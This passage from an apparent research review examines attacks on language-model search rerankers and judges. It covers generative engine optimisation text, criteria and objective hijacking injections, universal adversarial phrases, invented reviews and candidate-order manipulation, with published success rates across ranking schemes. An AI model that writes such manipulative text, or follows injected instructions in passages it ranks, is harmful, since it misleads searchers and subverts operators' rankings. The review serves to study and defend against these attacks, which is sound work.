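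Pfrommer and colleagues took the lowest-ranked of eight products in each of 50 categories. The text they added moved it up by an average of 5.0 places with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 with Llama 3 70B. They then put the text written for GPT-4 Turbo on web pages and gave the links to Perplexity's Sonar Large Online. The products still rose by an average of 2.9 places. The researchers told the model which pages to read, so this test skipped the search step.

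This method often produced openly manipulative text. Tang and colleagues found promotional words from their banned list in 50% to 76% of its additions, depending on the model and products. So even a fluent addition can be easy for a human reader to recognize.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, tried both gradient optimisation and text written by a language model. For the first, they gave the small open model Llama-3.1-8B examples of the target model's rankings to imitate, then optimised a short string against Llama. For the second, a language model wrote either an argument for the desired ranking or a customer review comparing the product with its rivals, then revised the text according to how the target model ranked the product.

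They tested these methods on products from Amazon searches, always trying to promote the last of ten. Without added text, that product never reached the top five. For beauty products ranked by GPT-4o, the gradient string put it first in 37% of trials, the written argument in 82% and the review in 85%. Across 15 product categories and four commercial models, the best method averaged 80%.

These figures do not prove that natural language is more persuasive than gibberish. The program optimised the gibberish string on a stand-in model but revised the arguments and reviews using the target model's own rankings. In the main tests, the model that ranked the products also wrote the arguments and reviews, and it may have responded well to text that resembled its own reasoning.

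### Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

Researchers disagree on what to call these methods. Pfrommer and colleagues treat their additions as an attack. Kumar and Lakkaraju say a seller's use of their method is not malicious, but warn that it could distort competition. Jin and colleagues present their method as a way to help small businesses, whose products may rank so low in search results that a model never recommends them.

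Search engine optimisation has long had a similar dividing line. Jin and colleagues contrast accepted practices, such as meaningful web addresses and image descriptions, with "black-hat" methods such as keyword stuffing. The accepted practices make a page easier to use or understand. Text aimed at language models could be judged in a similar way, by whether it gives the person who made the query a better reason to choose the page.

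Adding query words passes this test if the page answers the query. The heading "Foods you can cook sous vide" would be reasonable on passage A because it describes what follows. On passage B it would mislead readers, who would find an article about a kitchen tool.

A claim must be true to pass, but for some kinds of addition, truth is not enough. In the coffee machine experiment, the listing still gave the correct price of $199 and the added gibberish made no false statement, but the user who asked for an affordable machine got a worse recommendation.

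The argument about small businesses is a good reason to stop models from copying the search order, but a weak defence of invented reviews. A large company can add them as easily as a small one, and every product that moves up pushes another down. Invented reviews also deceive shoppers, whichever company benefits.

Manipulation is hardest to distinguish from improvement when only the style of a page changes. Rewriting a confusing page helps its readers and may also raise its score. Lengthening a clear page because models tend to score longer text higher does not help readers, but the two changes can be hard to tell apart from the text alone. The author's desire for a higher rank does not distinguish them either, since nearly everyone who publishes a commercial page wants one.

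## Is comparing passages riskier than scoring them one at a time?

A search system's operator can have the model compare passages or score each one in its own prompt. If comparison is much easier to manipulate, separate scoring would be a simple precaution. Qian and colleagues suggest that comparison is more vulnerable. They describe a "ranking blind spot" in tasks where a model judges several documents at once.

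### The argument for a special weakness

Qian and colleagues do not set out their reasoning step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. In a comparison, rival passages share one prompt with the ranking instruction, so text in one passage can refer to the others.
2. The output is a single choice, so a small shift in the model's preference can reverse it.
3. The model has to hold one standard of relevance across several texts.
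4. Therefore comparison is easier to manipulate than separate scoring.

The conclusion is about a difference between two methods, but Qian and colleagues tested only one of them. Their experiments cover pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking, but not pointwise ranking, which scores each passage separately. Yin and colleagues also left out pointwise ranking, reasoning that these attacks target preferences among several passages. Success rates close to 100% show that comparison is vulnerable, but not that it is more vulnerable than separate scoring, which might have failed just as often.

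Criteria hijacking would have been easy to test on a pointwise ranker, because the attack doesn't change the operator's output format. If the model treated the marker as proof of relevance, it would output "yes" when the operator asked whether passage B answers the sous vide query. Objective hijacking would need only a new output instruction.

### Passages that share a prompt

The first premise is true, but an attacker may gain little from it. A pointwise prompt also puts the injected passage next to the operator's instruction, so the model can still confuse the two. The attacker loses only the chance to influence how the model processes the rival passages, and may not need it. Neither of Qian and colleagues' templates describes those passages. In the earlier yes-or-no example, passage A scored 1.9 and passage B 0.2. An injection that raised the probability of "yes" for B to 0.95 would bring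 B's score to 1.95 and put it first, without changing A's score.

Texts in the same prompt affect each other even when nobody is attacking. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama-3 models rank sets of three chatbot answers, then replaced one answer and kept the other two unchanged. The order of those two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replaced answer appeared. Separate scoring prevents this because the model gets each answer in its own prompt.

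Scoring passages separately also removes any advantage from the order of the candidates. *Ranked by Position* (2026) confirmed this for language models that recommend items such as films, but a listwise model built to ignore order also removed the advantage. On book recommendations, that design reduced ranking quality more than the other defences did. The author of a single web page does not control the order of the candidates, so manipulating the order matters less in passage ranking than injecting text.

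### A single choice

Comparing two answers directly turns small differences into decisions. Tripathi and colleagues had four open models judge pairs of answers that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. When the models scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, the two answers tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When the models compared them directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though the prompt allowed ties and told them to judge only the formatting.

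However, a tie can hide a real difference in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), this happened because the judge's separate scores took only about 20 different values. Those scores tied for 67% of pairs, while direct comparisons tied for 3.9%, and many of the extra decisions were correct. Forcing a choice can therefore amplify real differences in quality as well as irrelevant differences in style.

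Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style could reverse a model's decision, using MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers from six chatbots. They recorded which of two answers a model chose, told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts, and then had the first model judge again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the model scored each answer separately. All four models showed a similar gap.

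Some of this gap may come from rounding. If two answers score 5 and 4, rewriting the lower-scoring one to gain one point only produces a tie, so reversing the order takes two points. A tiny change could reverse the decision of a pairwise judge that preferred the rival by 51% to 49%. Tripathi and colleagues calculated their scores from token probabilities, which would almost never produce exact ties, so the high tie rate suggests they rounded to whole numbers. A pointwise ranker keeps the decimals because it has to put 100 passages in order, so passages scoring 1.90 and 1.91 could swap places as easily as two passages in a close pairwise comparison.

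In another experiment, they paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made only the worse answer more assertive. In direct comparisons, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B then picked the better answer much less often, especially when the worse one broke only one or two instructions. When the models scored each answer separately, accuracy hardly changed. Rounding cannot explain this, because two scores that differ after rounding are in the same order before it, so the better answer also had the higher score before rounding.

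### One standard for several texts

The third premise has the most direct experimental support, which comes from *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024). The study used 319 pairs of answers in which one followed the user's instruction and the other looked good but did not, along with 1,131 human judgements of ordinary answer pairs from MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model agreed with the human judges.

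| Model | Deceptive pairs, scored separately | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

In every row, comparing passages did worse than scoring them individually on deceptive pairs and better on ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance when it compared deceptive pairs, so it tended to prefer the attractive but wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the two methods differed by only six pairs out of 319. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the shrinking gap is a reason not to assume that current models behave like GPT-3.5 Turbo.

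Jeong and colleagues then asked the model for explanations and read 100 that had led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer before choosing it. In one case, the user had asked for a witty headline summarising an article about spinach and intelligence. The model noted that one headline might be exaggerated, then chose it for being more engaging. The model therefore often noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight when comparing the two answers.

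A further experiment tested whether reading the answers together caused the errors. In a method called PREPAIR, the model first analyses each answer in a separate prompt, then compares the two using both analyses. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 36% to 54%, whereas asking for the same kind of analysis inside a single pairwise prompt raised it only to 38%. Most of the gain therefore came from reading each answer separately. GPT-4o, which had little room to improve, reached 86% with both methods.

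Direct comparison can also fail to produce a consistent order. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples. Llama-3-70B did so in 7.6%. Separate scores can't contradict each other in this way, because numbers always have an order, but they do need to be calibrated to a common standard. Inconsistent comparisons don't prove that an attacker can control the result.

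So there is good evidence for the argument when the manipulation consists of attractive style. But that evidence comes from chatbot answers, and it may not apply to search passages or injected instructions.

### Short phrases that fool separate scoring

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different attack. They looked for a universal phrase of up to four words that would improve the rank of any text when added to the end. A program tried words from an English word list, kept the one that helped most, and then chose each additional word the same way.

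The attack targeted Flan-T5-XL, which judged summaries of news articles. The dataset had 100 articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. The program searched for the phrase using two summaries from each of 20 articles, and the researchers tested it on the other 80. They ran a separate search for each judging method.

Without an added phrase, the average rank of a summary is 8.5 out of 16. With the four-word phrase, almost every summary ranked first under separate scoring, for an average of 1.03, but the average under pairwise comparison was still 7.96. In sets of six chat replies, where the average rank without a phrase is 3.5, adding a phrase improved the average to 1.07 under separate scoring but only to 3.16 under comparison.

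The second premise also applies to separate scoring, as the scores behind these ranks show. Raina and colleagues calculated each score as the average of the grades 1 to 5, weighted by the probability that the model gave each grade. The phrase raised the mean score from 3.73 to 4.74. That was enough to overtake all 16 systems that wrote the summaries, because their average scores were between 3.61 and 3.79. A small increase in one score can therefore beat every rival at once, while an attacker under pairwise ranking has to win the comparisons one by one.

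The phrases aimed at separate scoring sometimes worked on other models too. They worked well on Llama-2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 when these models judged the continuity of chat replies. They failed when GPT-3.5 judged the overall quality of summaries. GPT-3.5 ranked a summary slightly lower with the four-word phrase than without it.

Raina and colleagues recommended comparison as a defence. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave the same advice after studying prompt injection against models that grade text. Tripathi and colleagues recommended the reverse, at least for judging whether an answer is correct or follows instructions.

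### What swapping the order does to an attack

Raina and colleagues suggest that comparison resisted their phrases because it judged each pair in both orders. Let F(x, y) be the probability that the model names the first text when x comes before y. The combined preference for x is

p = ½ [F(x, y) + 1 − F(y, x)].

Suppose the two texts are equally good, so F is 0.5 in both orders. An attacker adds a phrase to x that makes the model more likely to answer "A", whichever text is labelled "A". If F rises to 0.7 in both orders, p stays at ½ (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.5. To raise p, the phrase has to make "A" more likely when x comes first and less likely when x comes second. If F became 0.7 with x first and 0.3 with x second, p would rise to 0.7.

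Raina and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the swap. They reran the search for a phrase with the attacked summary always first, and then with it always second. The best average ranks were 6.17 and 7.06, respectively, compared with 6.97 for the best phrase when they used both orders. If the swap had been the main obstacle, removing it should have brought the average much closer to 1. They concluded that something else contributes a good deal to the robustness of comparison.

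They also propose another reason, which is that under separate scoring the program only has to find an odd string of words that the model happens to grade highly, while in a comparison that string has to beat whatever text is beside it. This fits the results, but the test with one order does not separate it from other explanations.

The choice of model may matter as well. Raina and colleagues searched for comparison phrases only on Flan-T5-XL, then tried those weak phrases on larger models. Yin and colleagues later found that injected instructions also rarely work on Flan-T5-XL in pairwise ranking, with success rates of at most 4.4%. Objective hijacking succeeded almost every time on Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model with a different architecture. The phrases might have failed partly because Flan-T5-XL is unusually hard to manipulate in comparisons, but that would not explain why it was so easy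 to manipulate when scoring passages separately.

### Whether the kind of attack explains the conflict

An instruction to choose the marked passage should still work when the passages are swapped, because the marker moves with the passage. A model that follows the instruction answers "A" when the injected passage comes first and "B" when it comes second. If it does so with probability 0.95 in each order, F is 0.95 when the injected passage comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so p is 0.95. In Yin and colleagues' pairwise trials, which used both orders, Llama-3.3-70B chose the injected passage all 4,096 times under objective hijacking. Style also moves with the passage, and Tripathi and colleagues found that rewriting reversed 35% of choices even when they combined both orders.

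The studies may therefore disagree because they used different attacks. Judging each pair in both orders would cancel the effect of text that pushes the model towards a particular label, but not the effect of text that makes the model favour whichever passage contains it. Style might also influence comparisons more than individual scores, since a confident answer stands out more beside a plain one.

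This would explain why instructions and style can succeed in comparisons, but it only partly explains Raina and colleagues' result. Their phrases remained weak even when the judge compared passages in a single order, where a push towards one label would have been enough. A full explanation also has to account for Flan-T5-XL and for the need to beat many different rivals.

Newer studies have tested both methods but have not settled which is riskier. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, ran 15 attacks, several of which injected instructions, on models that graded translations, code and other answers. The attacks altered a deliberately poor answer or added text to it, and the models were vulnerable both when they scored answers separately and when they compared them.

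The success rates for the two methods are not comparable, however. Li and colleagues counted any increase in the poor answer's score as a success under separate scoring, but required the poor answer to beat a good reference answer under comparison. Raising a score from 2 to 3 would count as a success under separate scoring, even if the reference answer would have scored 9. Scoring the reference answer too, and counting only the cases where the poor answer overtook it, would make the rates comparable.

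The study by Yang and colleagues has a similar problem. Its style edits improved results under both methods, but separate scores were on a nine-point scale and comparisons were on a much narrower one, so a larger number on the first scale does not mean a larger effect.

The claim that comparing passages is riskier remains untested for injected instructions, so operators have no good reason yet to expect that switching to separate scoring would stop these attacks. Small pointwise rerankers, which score one passage at a time, can also be vulnerable to much simpler text, such as repeated query words.

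### An experiment that would test the hypothesis

The experiment needs the same passages, models and definition of success for every method. Researchers could use the graded passages in the TREC sets, pairing a passage of grade 3 with one of grade 0, 1 or 2 and keeping only the pairs that every method orders correctly before the attack. They would then add a phrase optimised to make the model answer "A" to the worse passage, add an instruction to treat the marked passage as the most relevant, or make its style more assertive.

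Each model would rank every pair of passages in three ways: by scoring each passage separately without rounding, by comparing the two in one order, and by comparing them in both orders. An attack would count as successful only if it moved the worse passage above the better one. A phrase designed to make the model answer "A" has no obvious equivalent in a yes-or-no prompt, so the test of separate scoring would need its own phrase, designed to make the model answer "yes" and found with the same number of search steps.

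If the hypothesis is right, comparing each pair in both orders should defeat most of the phrases aimed at "A" but make little difference to the marked-passage instruction. The case for a special weakness in comparison depends on how often that instruction succeeds when passages are scored separately. If it succeeds about as often as under comparison, the weakness lies in how models handle instructions inside documents, and the number of passages in the prompt matters little. If it succeeds much less often, Qian and colleagues are right about comparison, and the pairs with the closest grades would show how much of the difference comes from forcing a choice.

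## How the attack carries over between pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking

An attacker usually cannot tell whether a search system compares passages in pairs, picks the best of a small set or orders a whole list, so an injection is more dangerous if the same text works under all three schemes. Qian and colleagues tested their two templates, criteria hijacking and objective hijacking, under each scheme. Criteria hijacking carried over well on the larger models, but objective hijacking lost much of its effect in listwise ranking.

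### The experiment and its results

Qian and colleagues used passages from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks, with the human assessors' relevance grades. For pairwise ranking, they matched a passage of grade 3 with one of a lower grade. For listwise ranking, they made lists of four passages with different grades. They first ran the model on clean text, then added the injection to the end of a passage it had not preferred. They ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model, scheme, injection and year.

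The setwise design is less clear. The paper's appendix describes trials in which every grade-0 passage among the top 100 carried the injection, which would often give the attack several chances to succeed. Yin and colleagues, who worked from the released code, describe sets of four with one injected passage. Their setwise rates are close to the original rates for most models, so the original figures probably come from the same design.

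The table gives the original attack success rates on the 2019 data, in per cent.

| Model | Objective, pairwise | Objective, setwise | Objective, listwise | Criteria, pairwise | Criteria, setwise | Criteria, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8 | 92.1 | 16.3 | 3.1 | 69.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 | 71.6 | 20.0 | 26.8 | 61.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4 | 92.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 97.6 |
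| Gemma-3-12B | 99.0 | 95.6 | 45.3 | 91.6 | 91.2 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0 | 98.3 | 59.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

For Qwen3-32B, objective hijacking falls from 99.4% in pairwise ranking to 52.0% in listwise ranking, while criteria hijacking stays between 95% and 98% throughout. (The counts printed beside the 52.0%, 2,101 of 3,942, actually give 53.3%.)

The larger number of rivals in a list does not explain the fall. An injected passage has to outrank one rival in a pair and three in a list of four. If it outranked each rival independently with probability 0.994, it would outrank all three with probability 0.994³, or about 98%.

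On the two smallest models, criteria hijacking is oddly more effective against three rivals (setwise) than against one (pairwise). On Qwen3-1.7B, it succeeded in 3.1% of pairwise trials and 69.4% of setwise trials. Neither research team explains this. An operator who tested that model only on pairs would wrongly conclude that it was nearly immune to the attack.

### Why a full list weakens objective hijacking

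The output format probably explains much of the drop. In pairwise and setwise ranking, the model can answer with just the label of the marked passage, but in listwise ranking that label fills at most the first place. The model still has to order the other three passages, most obviously by judging their relevance, which is the task the injection was meant to replace. Criteria hijacking avoids this problem because it leaves the ranking task in place.

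Yin and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B fit this explanation. Under objective hijacking, the model put the injected passage first in 41% of listwise trials, gave a valid order with a different passage first in 33%, and produced unusable output in 26%. Under criteria hijacking, it put the injected passage first in 97% of trials, and only 14 outputs were unusable.

But format cannot be the whole explanation. Under objective hijacking, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid order in all its listwise trials but put the injected passage first in only 22% of them. Gemma-3-27B also wrote valid orders, and put the injected passage first in 93% of them. Models evidently differ in whether they can fit the injected task into the operator's format.

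Rates as low as 22% may not show that a model followed the injection. If the added text confused the model and it picked at random, the injected passage would come first in 25% of four-passage lists. Repeating the trials with harmless added text would show how much of the effect comes from confusion.

### The reproduction

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment for a paper at SIGIR 2026, an information retrieval conference. They used the same models and the released code, but ran the models with newer software. The table shows the difference in percentage points between their success rates and the original ones on the 2019 data, averaged over eight models.

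| Scheme | Objective hijacking | Criteria hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Setwise | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Listwise | 10.1 | 3.8 |

Some results for the smaller models differ greatly between the two studies, although the averages do not show it. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of criteria hijacking fell from 26.8% to 8.0% in pairwise ranking and rose from 61.7% to 83.8% in setwise ranking. Both studies found the attack more successful in setwise ranking, but by 35 percentage points in one and 76 in the other. Yin and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to small differences in the computing environment. If so, a single measured rate for a model of this size is not very informative.

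The results differ most for objective hijacking in listwise ranking, where the rate fell from 78.9% to 54.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 59.3% to 40.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The original prompt for this setting was faulty, but that error does not fully explain the published figures. The original study counted 3,971 valid outputs for GPT-4.1-mini, while the corrected prompt produced only 3,502. The released prompt may not be the one used for the original results.

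The correction also made the listwise text different from the one used for pairs and sets, so Yin and colleagues left listwise objective hijacking out of their later analyses. The fall from 95.9% to 54.9% for Qwen3-32B therefore reflects a change in wording as well as in scheme. Criteria hijacking is better evidence on whether one text works across all three schemes.

Some original listwise figures also rest on few valid outputs. For Gemma-3-27B, the 2019 rates of 94.9% and 97.6% come from 256 and 293 outputs. Samples of that size keep random error to a point or two. But if Qian and colleagues ran all 4,096 trials, only 6% or 7% gave valid outputs, and those trials may not have been typical. The reproduction largely removes this doubt, since it obtained 3,815 and 4,077 valid outputs from the same model and found rates of 92.8% and 99.4%.

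Because the two studies share their code and test design, their agreement is weak evidence about other designs, such as longer lists. A later experiment in *Can It Reach the Generator?* adds a little evidence by reusing the criteria-hijacking text in a listwise ranker that ordered ten products from Amazon searches. With the list of candidates held fixed, Qwen3-8B moved the injected product from tenth place to an average rank of 3.8. This is a strong effect, though the product often fell short of first place.

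### Front or back of the passage

In the main trials, the injection came at the end of the passage. Qian and colleagues also tried criteria hijacking at the beginning, partly because an operator who shortens passages would cut off text at the end. They concluded that position makes no difference, but their own pairwise success rate for Qwen3-32B was 95.1% with the injection at the end and 58.8% with it at the beginning. Yin and colleagues, who tested more models and schemes, found almost the same drop, from 95.4% to 57.9%, though the effect of placement varied across their results.

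| Model | Scheme and injection | Back, % | Front, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Pairwise, criteria | 95.4 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Setwise, criteria | 96.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Pairwise, criteria | 83.7 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Setwise, criteria | 70.6 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Setwise, objective | 56.0 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Pairwise, criteria | 38.2 | 47.0 |

In pairwise ranking, most models responded about equally to injections placed at the front or the back, and Qwen3-32B was the exception. In setwise ranking, placing the injection at the back usually worked better, by around 20 points for most Qwen3 models under criteria hijacking and by 10 to 20 points for Gemma-3 models under objective hijacking. In listwise ranking, the back had a smaller advantage in many settings.

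Yin and colleagues suggest that placement matters less in pairs because a prompt with two passages has less text competing with the injection. This may be right on average, but it does not explain why the success of the same injection on Qwen3-32B depended heavily on placement in pairs and hardly at all in sets of four. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar total size that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, the injection even worked better at the front. Testing one position can therefore underestimate how well an attack would work at the other.

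In studies outside ranking, injections also tend to work better at the end of a text. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of injections in long documents, moving the injection from the front to the end raised the success rate in code review from 53% to 87%. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) examined agents that read several sources, such as the files in a code repository, and found that injections at the end of a source were often more effective. The order in which the agents read the sources made little difference.

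Placement can have a different effect when the added text contains no instruction. When Tamber and Lin inserted unrelated sentences into relevant passages, the language models that graded them were usually easier to fool when the sentence came first. BGE-base, a small model that can serve as a first-stage retriever, showed the opposite pattern, ranking the altered passage in the top five in 34% of trials with the sentence at the start and 60% with it at the end. An injected instruction works only if the model acts on it, but here the attacker wants the model to overlook the added text, so the same placement may not suit both.

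### The operator's wording

The attack's effect can also depend on how the operator words the pairwise prompt. Qian and colleagues took ten queries on popular topics, such as "best travel destinations", and the ten web pages that Google ranked highest for each. They chose whichever page the model had ranked last, added text at the end that redefined relevance, and tried eleven versions of the pairwise prompt. With Llama-3-8B, the page moved by an average of 2.1 places under one version and 4.7 under another.

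The attack had some effect under every prompt wording, but it is harder to tell whether some wordings weaken it more than others. The results varied widely from query to query, with standard deviations of 2.1 to 3.5 places, and with ten queries the differences between prompts could easily be due to chance.

### Passage length

An instruction of fixed length makes up more of a short passage than of a long one, so it may have more influence there. Yin and colleagues looked for this effect across test sets from different fields. Attack success rates were highest on DBpedia, a set of descriptions of people, places and other entities that averages about 50 words per passage. Rates were higher on TREC-COVID, with 161 words per passage, than on Touché-2020, with 292.

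SciFact is an exception to this pattern. Its passages average 214 words, fewer than those of Touché-2020, but the attacks succeeded less often. Yin and colleagues attribute this to SciFact's relevance grades, which mark passages only as relevant or not, whereas the other sets use several levels. The trials draw passages from different levels, so the grading scheme affects which passages compete. This explanation is plausible, but comparing test sets cannot isolate the effect of length, because the sets also differ in subject, grading and style.

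The evidence from agents is also weak. In *Where You Inject Matters*, attacks succeeded slightly less often in longer files, but the trend was not statistically significant. The high success rates in *LongPIBench* show that length alone is not a defence. A better test would take one set of passages, lengthen each with neutral text on the same topic, and keep the query, the rivals and the injection unchanged.

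### Subject domain

Yin and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on the subject, using the same four specialised sets, which cover biomedical research, arguments on disputed questions, scientific fact-checking and entity search. For each model, they compared the attack's average success rate on these sets with its average on the general TREC sets. The correlation was 0.969, so models that were easy to manipulate on general web passages were also easy to manipulate on specialised ones.

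Every model's rate was only slightly lower on the specialised sets. The high correlation alone does not show this, since it would have been the same if every rate had halved. It was calculated from few models, about seven judging by the reported p-value of 0.0003, and mostly reflects their wide range, from quite resistant to almost completely vulnerable. It is good evidence that a vulnerable model stays vulnerable on a new subject, but it would not reliably distinguish two models with similar rates.

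### The order of the candidates

A listwise ranking can also change when nobody alters the text. *Ranked by Position*, a July 2026 study of recommendation systems, examined an attacker who can change only the order of the candidates in the prompt. A web author cannot control that order, but a company that sends its own list of products to a shared ranking service can, and it can resubmit the list in different orders.

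The researchers used lists of 25 films, books or fashion items. In each list they chose a target that the user had not gone on to rate, tried 50 random orders, and kept the one that gave the target its best rank. They then measured how often this brought a target into the top five that would not normally be there:

promo@5 = share of targets with average rank ≥ 6 and best rank ≤ 5,

where the average and the best are taken over the 50 orders and first place counts as rank 1. For Llama-3.2-3B, promo@5 was 12% for films, 30% for fashion and 48% for books. The highest value among eight models was 57%, for Qwen3-8B on books. The type of product mattered much more than the size of the model. The researchers suggest that a model relies more on position when the descriptions tell it less about what the user wants, but they did not test this directly.

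These figures are for an attacker who makes 50 attempts. For Llama-3.2-3B on films, one random order achieved the same result for only 2.3% of targets, and trying five orders achieved it for 6.7%. A single submission is a weak attack, so a service could limit the damage by restricting how often a client may resubmit the same list.

Telling the model to ignore the order did not help. Promo@5 stayed between 12% and 13% across five phrasings of the instruction. Order sensitivity thus seems to be a different weakness from prompt injection, in which the model follows written instructions too readily.

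The best position varies between systems. Targets in the film lists did best a little before the middle, and worse in first place or near the end. In the product rankings of *Can It Reach the Generator?*, moving an injected product from sixth to tenth in the prompt made the reranker more likely to place it in the top three, but made the product less likely to be recommended when the model wrote the final answer directly from the list.

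Order effects can be large enough to distort a test of injected text. In the film experiment, a favourable position raised the target film by 1.9 places on average, while adding the user's favourite genre to its description raised it by 0.3. Keeping the order the same in the clean and attacked runs avoids mistaking an effect of position for an effect of the injected text.

An operator can estimate the risk without carrying out an attack, by shuffling some ordinary lists and checking how much the output changes. *Ranked by Position* measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of items and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Across 24 combinations of model and product type, the correlation between average τ and promo@5 was −0.97, so less stable rankers were easier to exploit. Controlling for product type weakened the correlation to −0.78. Among the eight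 models on films alone, it was −0.54, which could be chance. The check is better for finding risky applications than for choosing which model to use in one.

All of these rerankers had extra training for recommendation and scored each candidate from token probabilities. A model that writes out its ranking, as with the RankGPT prompt, may react differently to the order.

### Three meanings of transfer

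An attack that "transfers" could mean that the same text works under another ranking scheme, on another model or in another domain, and the evidence differs for each.

The evidence that an attack carries over between schemes is clearest for criteria hijacking, because the same template worked in pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking on the larger models. For objective hijacking, the evidence covers only pairwise and setwise ranking, because the corrected listwise version had different wording. Both studies report only overall rates for each scheme, so they do not show whether the passages that won their pairwise comparisons also came first in lists. Researchers could test this by ranking the same injected passage against the same competing passages under all three schemes.

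The fixed templates have been tested on the most models, eight in the original study and several more in the reproduction. They were not tuned to each model, and the success rate of pairwise criteria hijacking ranged from 3% to 100% in the original study. *Led to Mislead* (2026) instead tested passages that a language model had written to rank highly, using four rankers. Against RankLLM, a reranker based on a language model, its method had a success rate of 88.7% on the easier of two groups of target documents, but only 19.0% of the documents reached the top ten. This success rate evidently includes gains that fall far short of first place, so it is not comparable with the rates for the fixed templates.

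The templates worked on all four specialised collections, and criteria hijacking also worked on product listings. These tests changed the subject but otherwise kept conditions favourable to the attacker, with the injected passage already among the candidates.

An attacker on the open web may have to develop text for one model, ranking scheme and subject, then use it against a system that differs in all three. Published tests mostly change one of these at a time. A fixed template may work better when all three change than text optimised for a particular model and prompt, but no study has compared the two directly under these conditions.

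## From winning one comparison to leading a full search result

Most of the success rates so far come from a single prompt with two to four passages. In a search system, one such prompt determines very little of the final ranking. The first-stage retriever has to find the page, the sorting procedure then combines the results of many prompts, and other authors may have added manipulative text to their own pages.

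### Four wins in a row

Yin and colleagues used setwise heap sort to rerank 100 passages, with four passages per prompt. Each prompt contains a parent in the heap and its three children. If the model picks a child, that child swaps places with its parent. The heap has one passage at the top, then 3, 9 and 27 on the levels below, which leaves 60 at the bottom. A passage from the bottom must therefore win four comparisons to reach the top.

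If a manipulated passage wins each prompt independently with probability p, it reaches the top with probability p⁴. The table applies to a system that fills the heap in BM25 order.

| BM25 rank | Wins needed | Reaches first place at a 95% win rate | At a 60% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 5–13 | 2 | 90% | 36% |
| 14–40 | 3 | 86% | 22% |
| 41–100 | 4 | 81% | 13% |

The wins are probably not independent, because the query, the model and the injected text stay the same across prompts. Suppose the 60% is an average because the injection always works on 60% of queries and never on the rest. A passage from the bottom would then reach first place 60% of the time, not 13%. But the rivals near the top have already won their own comparisons, so they should be harder to beat than the average rival. Published success rates average over all rivals, so they do not show which effect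 is larger.

Most attackers also do not need first place, and an injected passage can miss it and still finish in the top ten. A passage that is not chosen in one prompt stays in the heap. After removing the best passage, the system repairs the heap with new prompts, some of which may include the injected passage again.

Under bubble sort, a passage at rank 80 that wins 95% of its comparisons has a 0.95⁷⁹, or about 2%, chance of reaching first place in a single pass, though it can climb further in later passes. RankGPT's sliding window is easier for the attacker because a passage at rank 100 only has to finish in the top half of eight windows and then come first in the ninth.

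### When every irrelevant page carries the injection

Two studies measured what injections do to a full ranking. Qian and colleagues added injected text to every grade-0 passage among the top 100 for each query. On the 2019 TREC set, nDCG@10 fell from 0.693 to 0.105 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.743 to 0.074 for Llama-3-70B. On the 2020 set, the scores after the attack were 0.031 for the 8B model and 0.019 for the 70B model. They did not say which ranking scheme or which of their two injections produced these figures.

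Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with setwise heap sort on fifteen models, using injections at both the front and the back of the passage. Average nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295. The injections had almost no effect on two Flan-T5 models and Gemma-3-1B, which ranked so badly on clean passages (0.233) that its score had little room to fall. For the other twelve models, the average fell from 0.691 to 0.235.

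BM25 alone scored 0.506. In 47 of the 48 tests on those twelve models, the attacked ranking was worse than the BM25 order the model had started from.

Placement mattered more here than the type of injection. On average, injected text lowered nDCG@10 by 0.11 more at the back of the passage than at the front. For Llama-3.1-8B under objective hijacking, the score was 0.162 with the text at the back and 0.517 at the front. The average difference between objective and criteria hijacking was 0.009.

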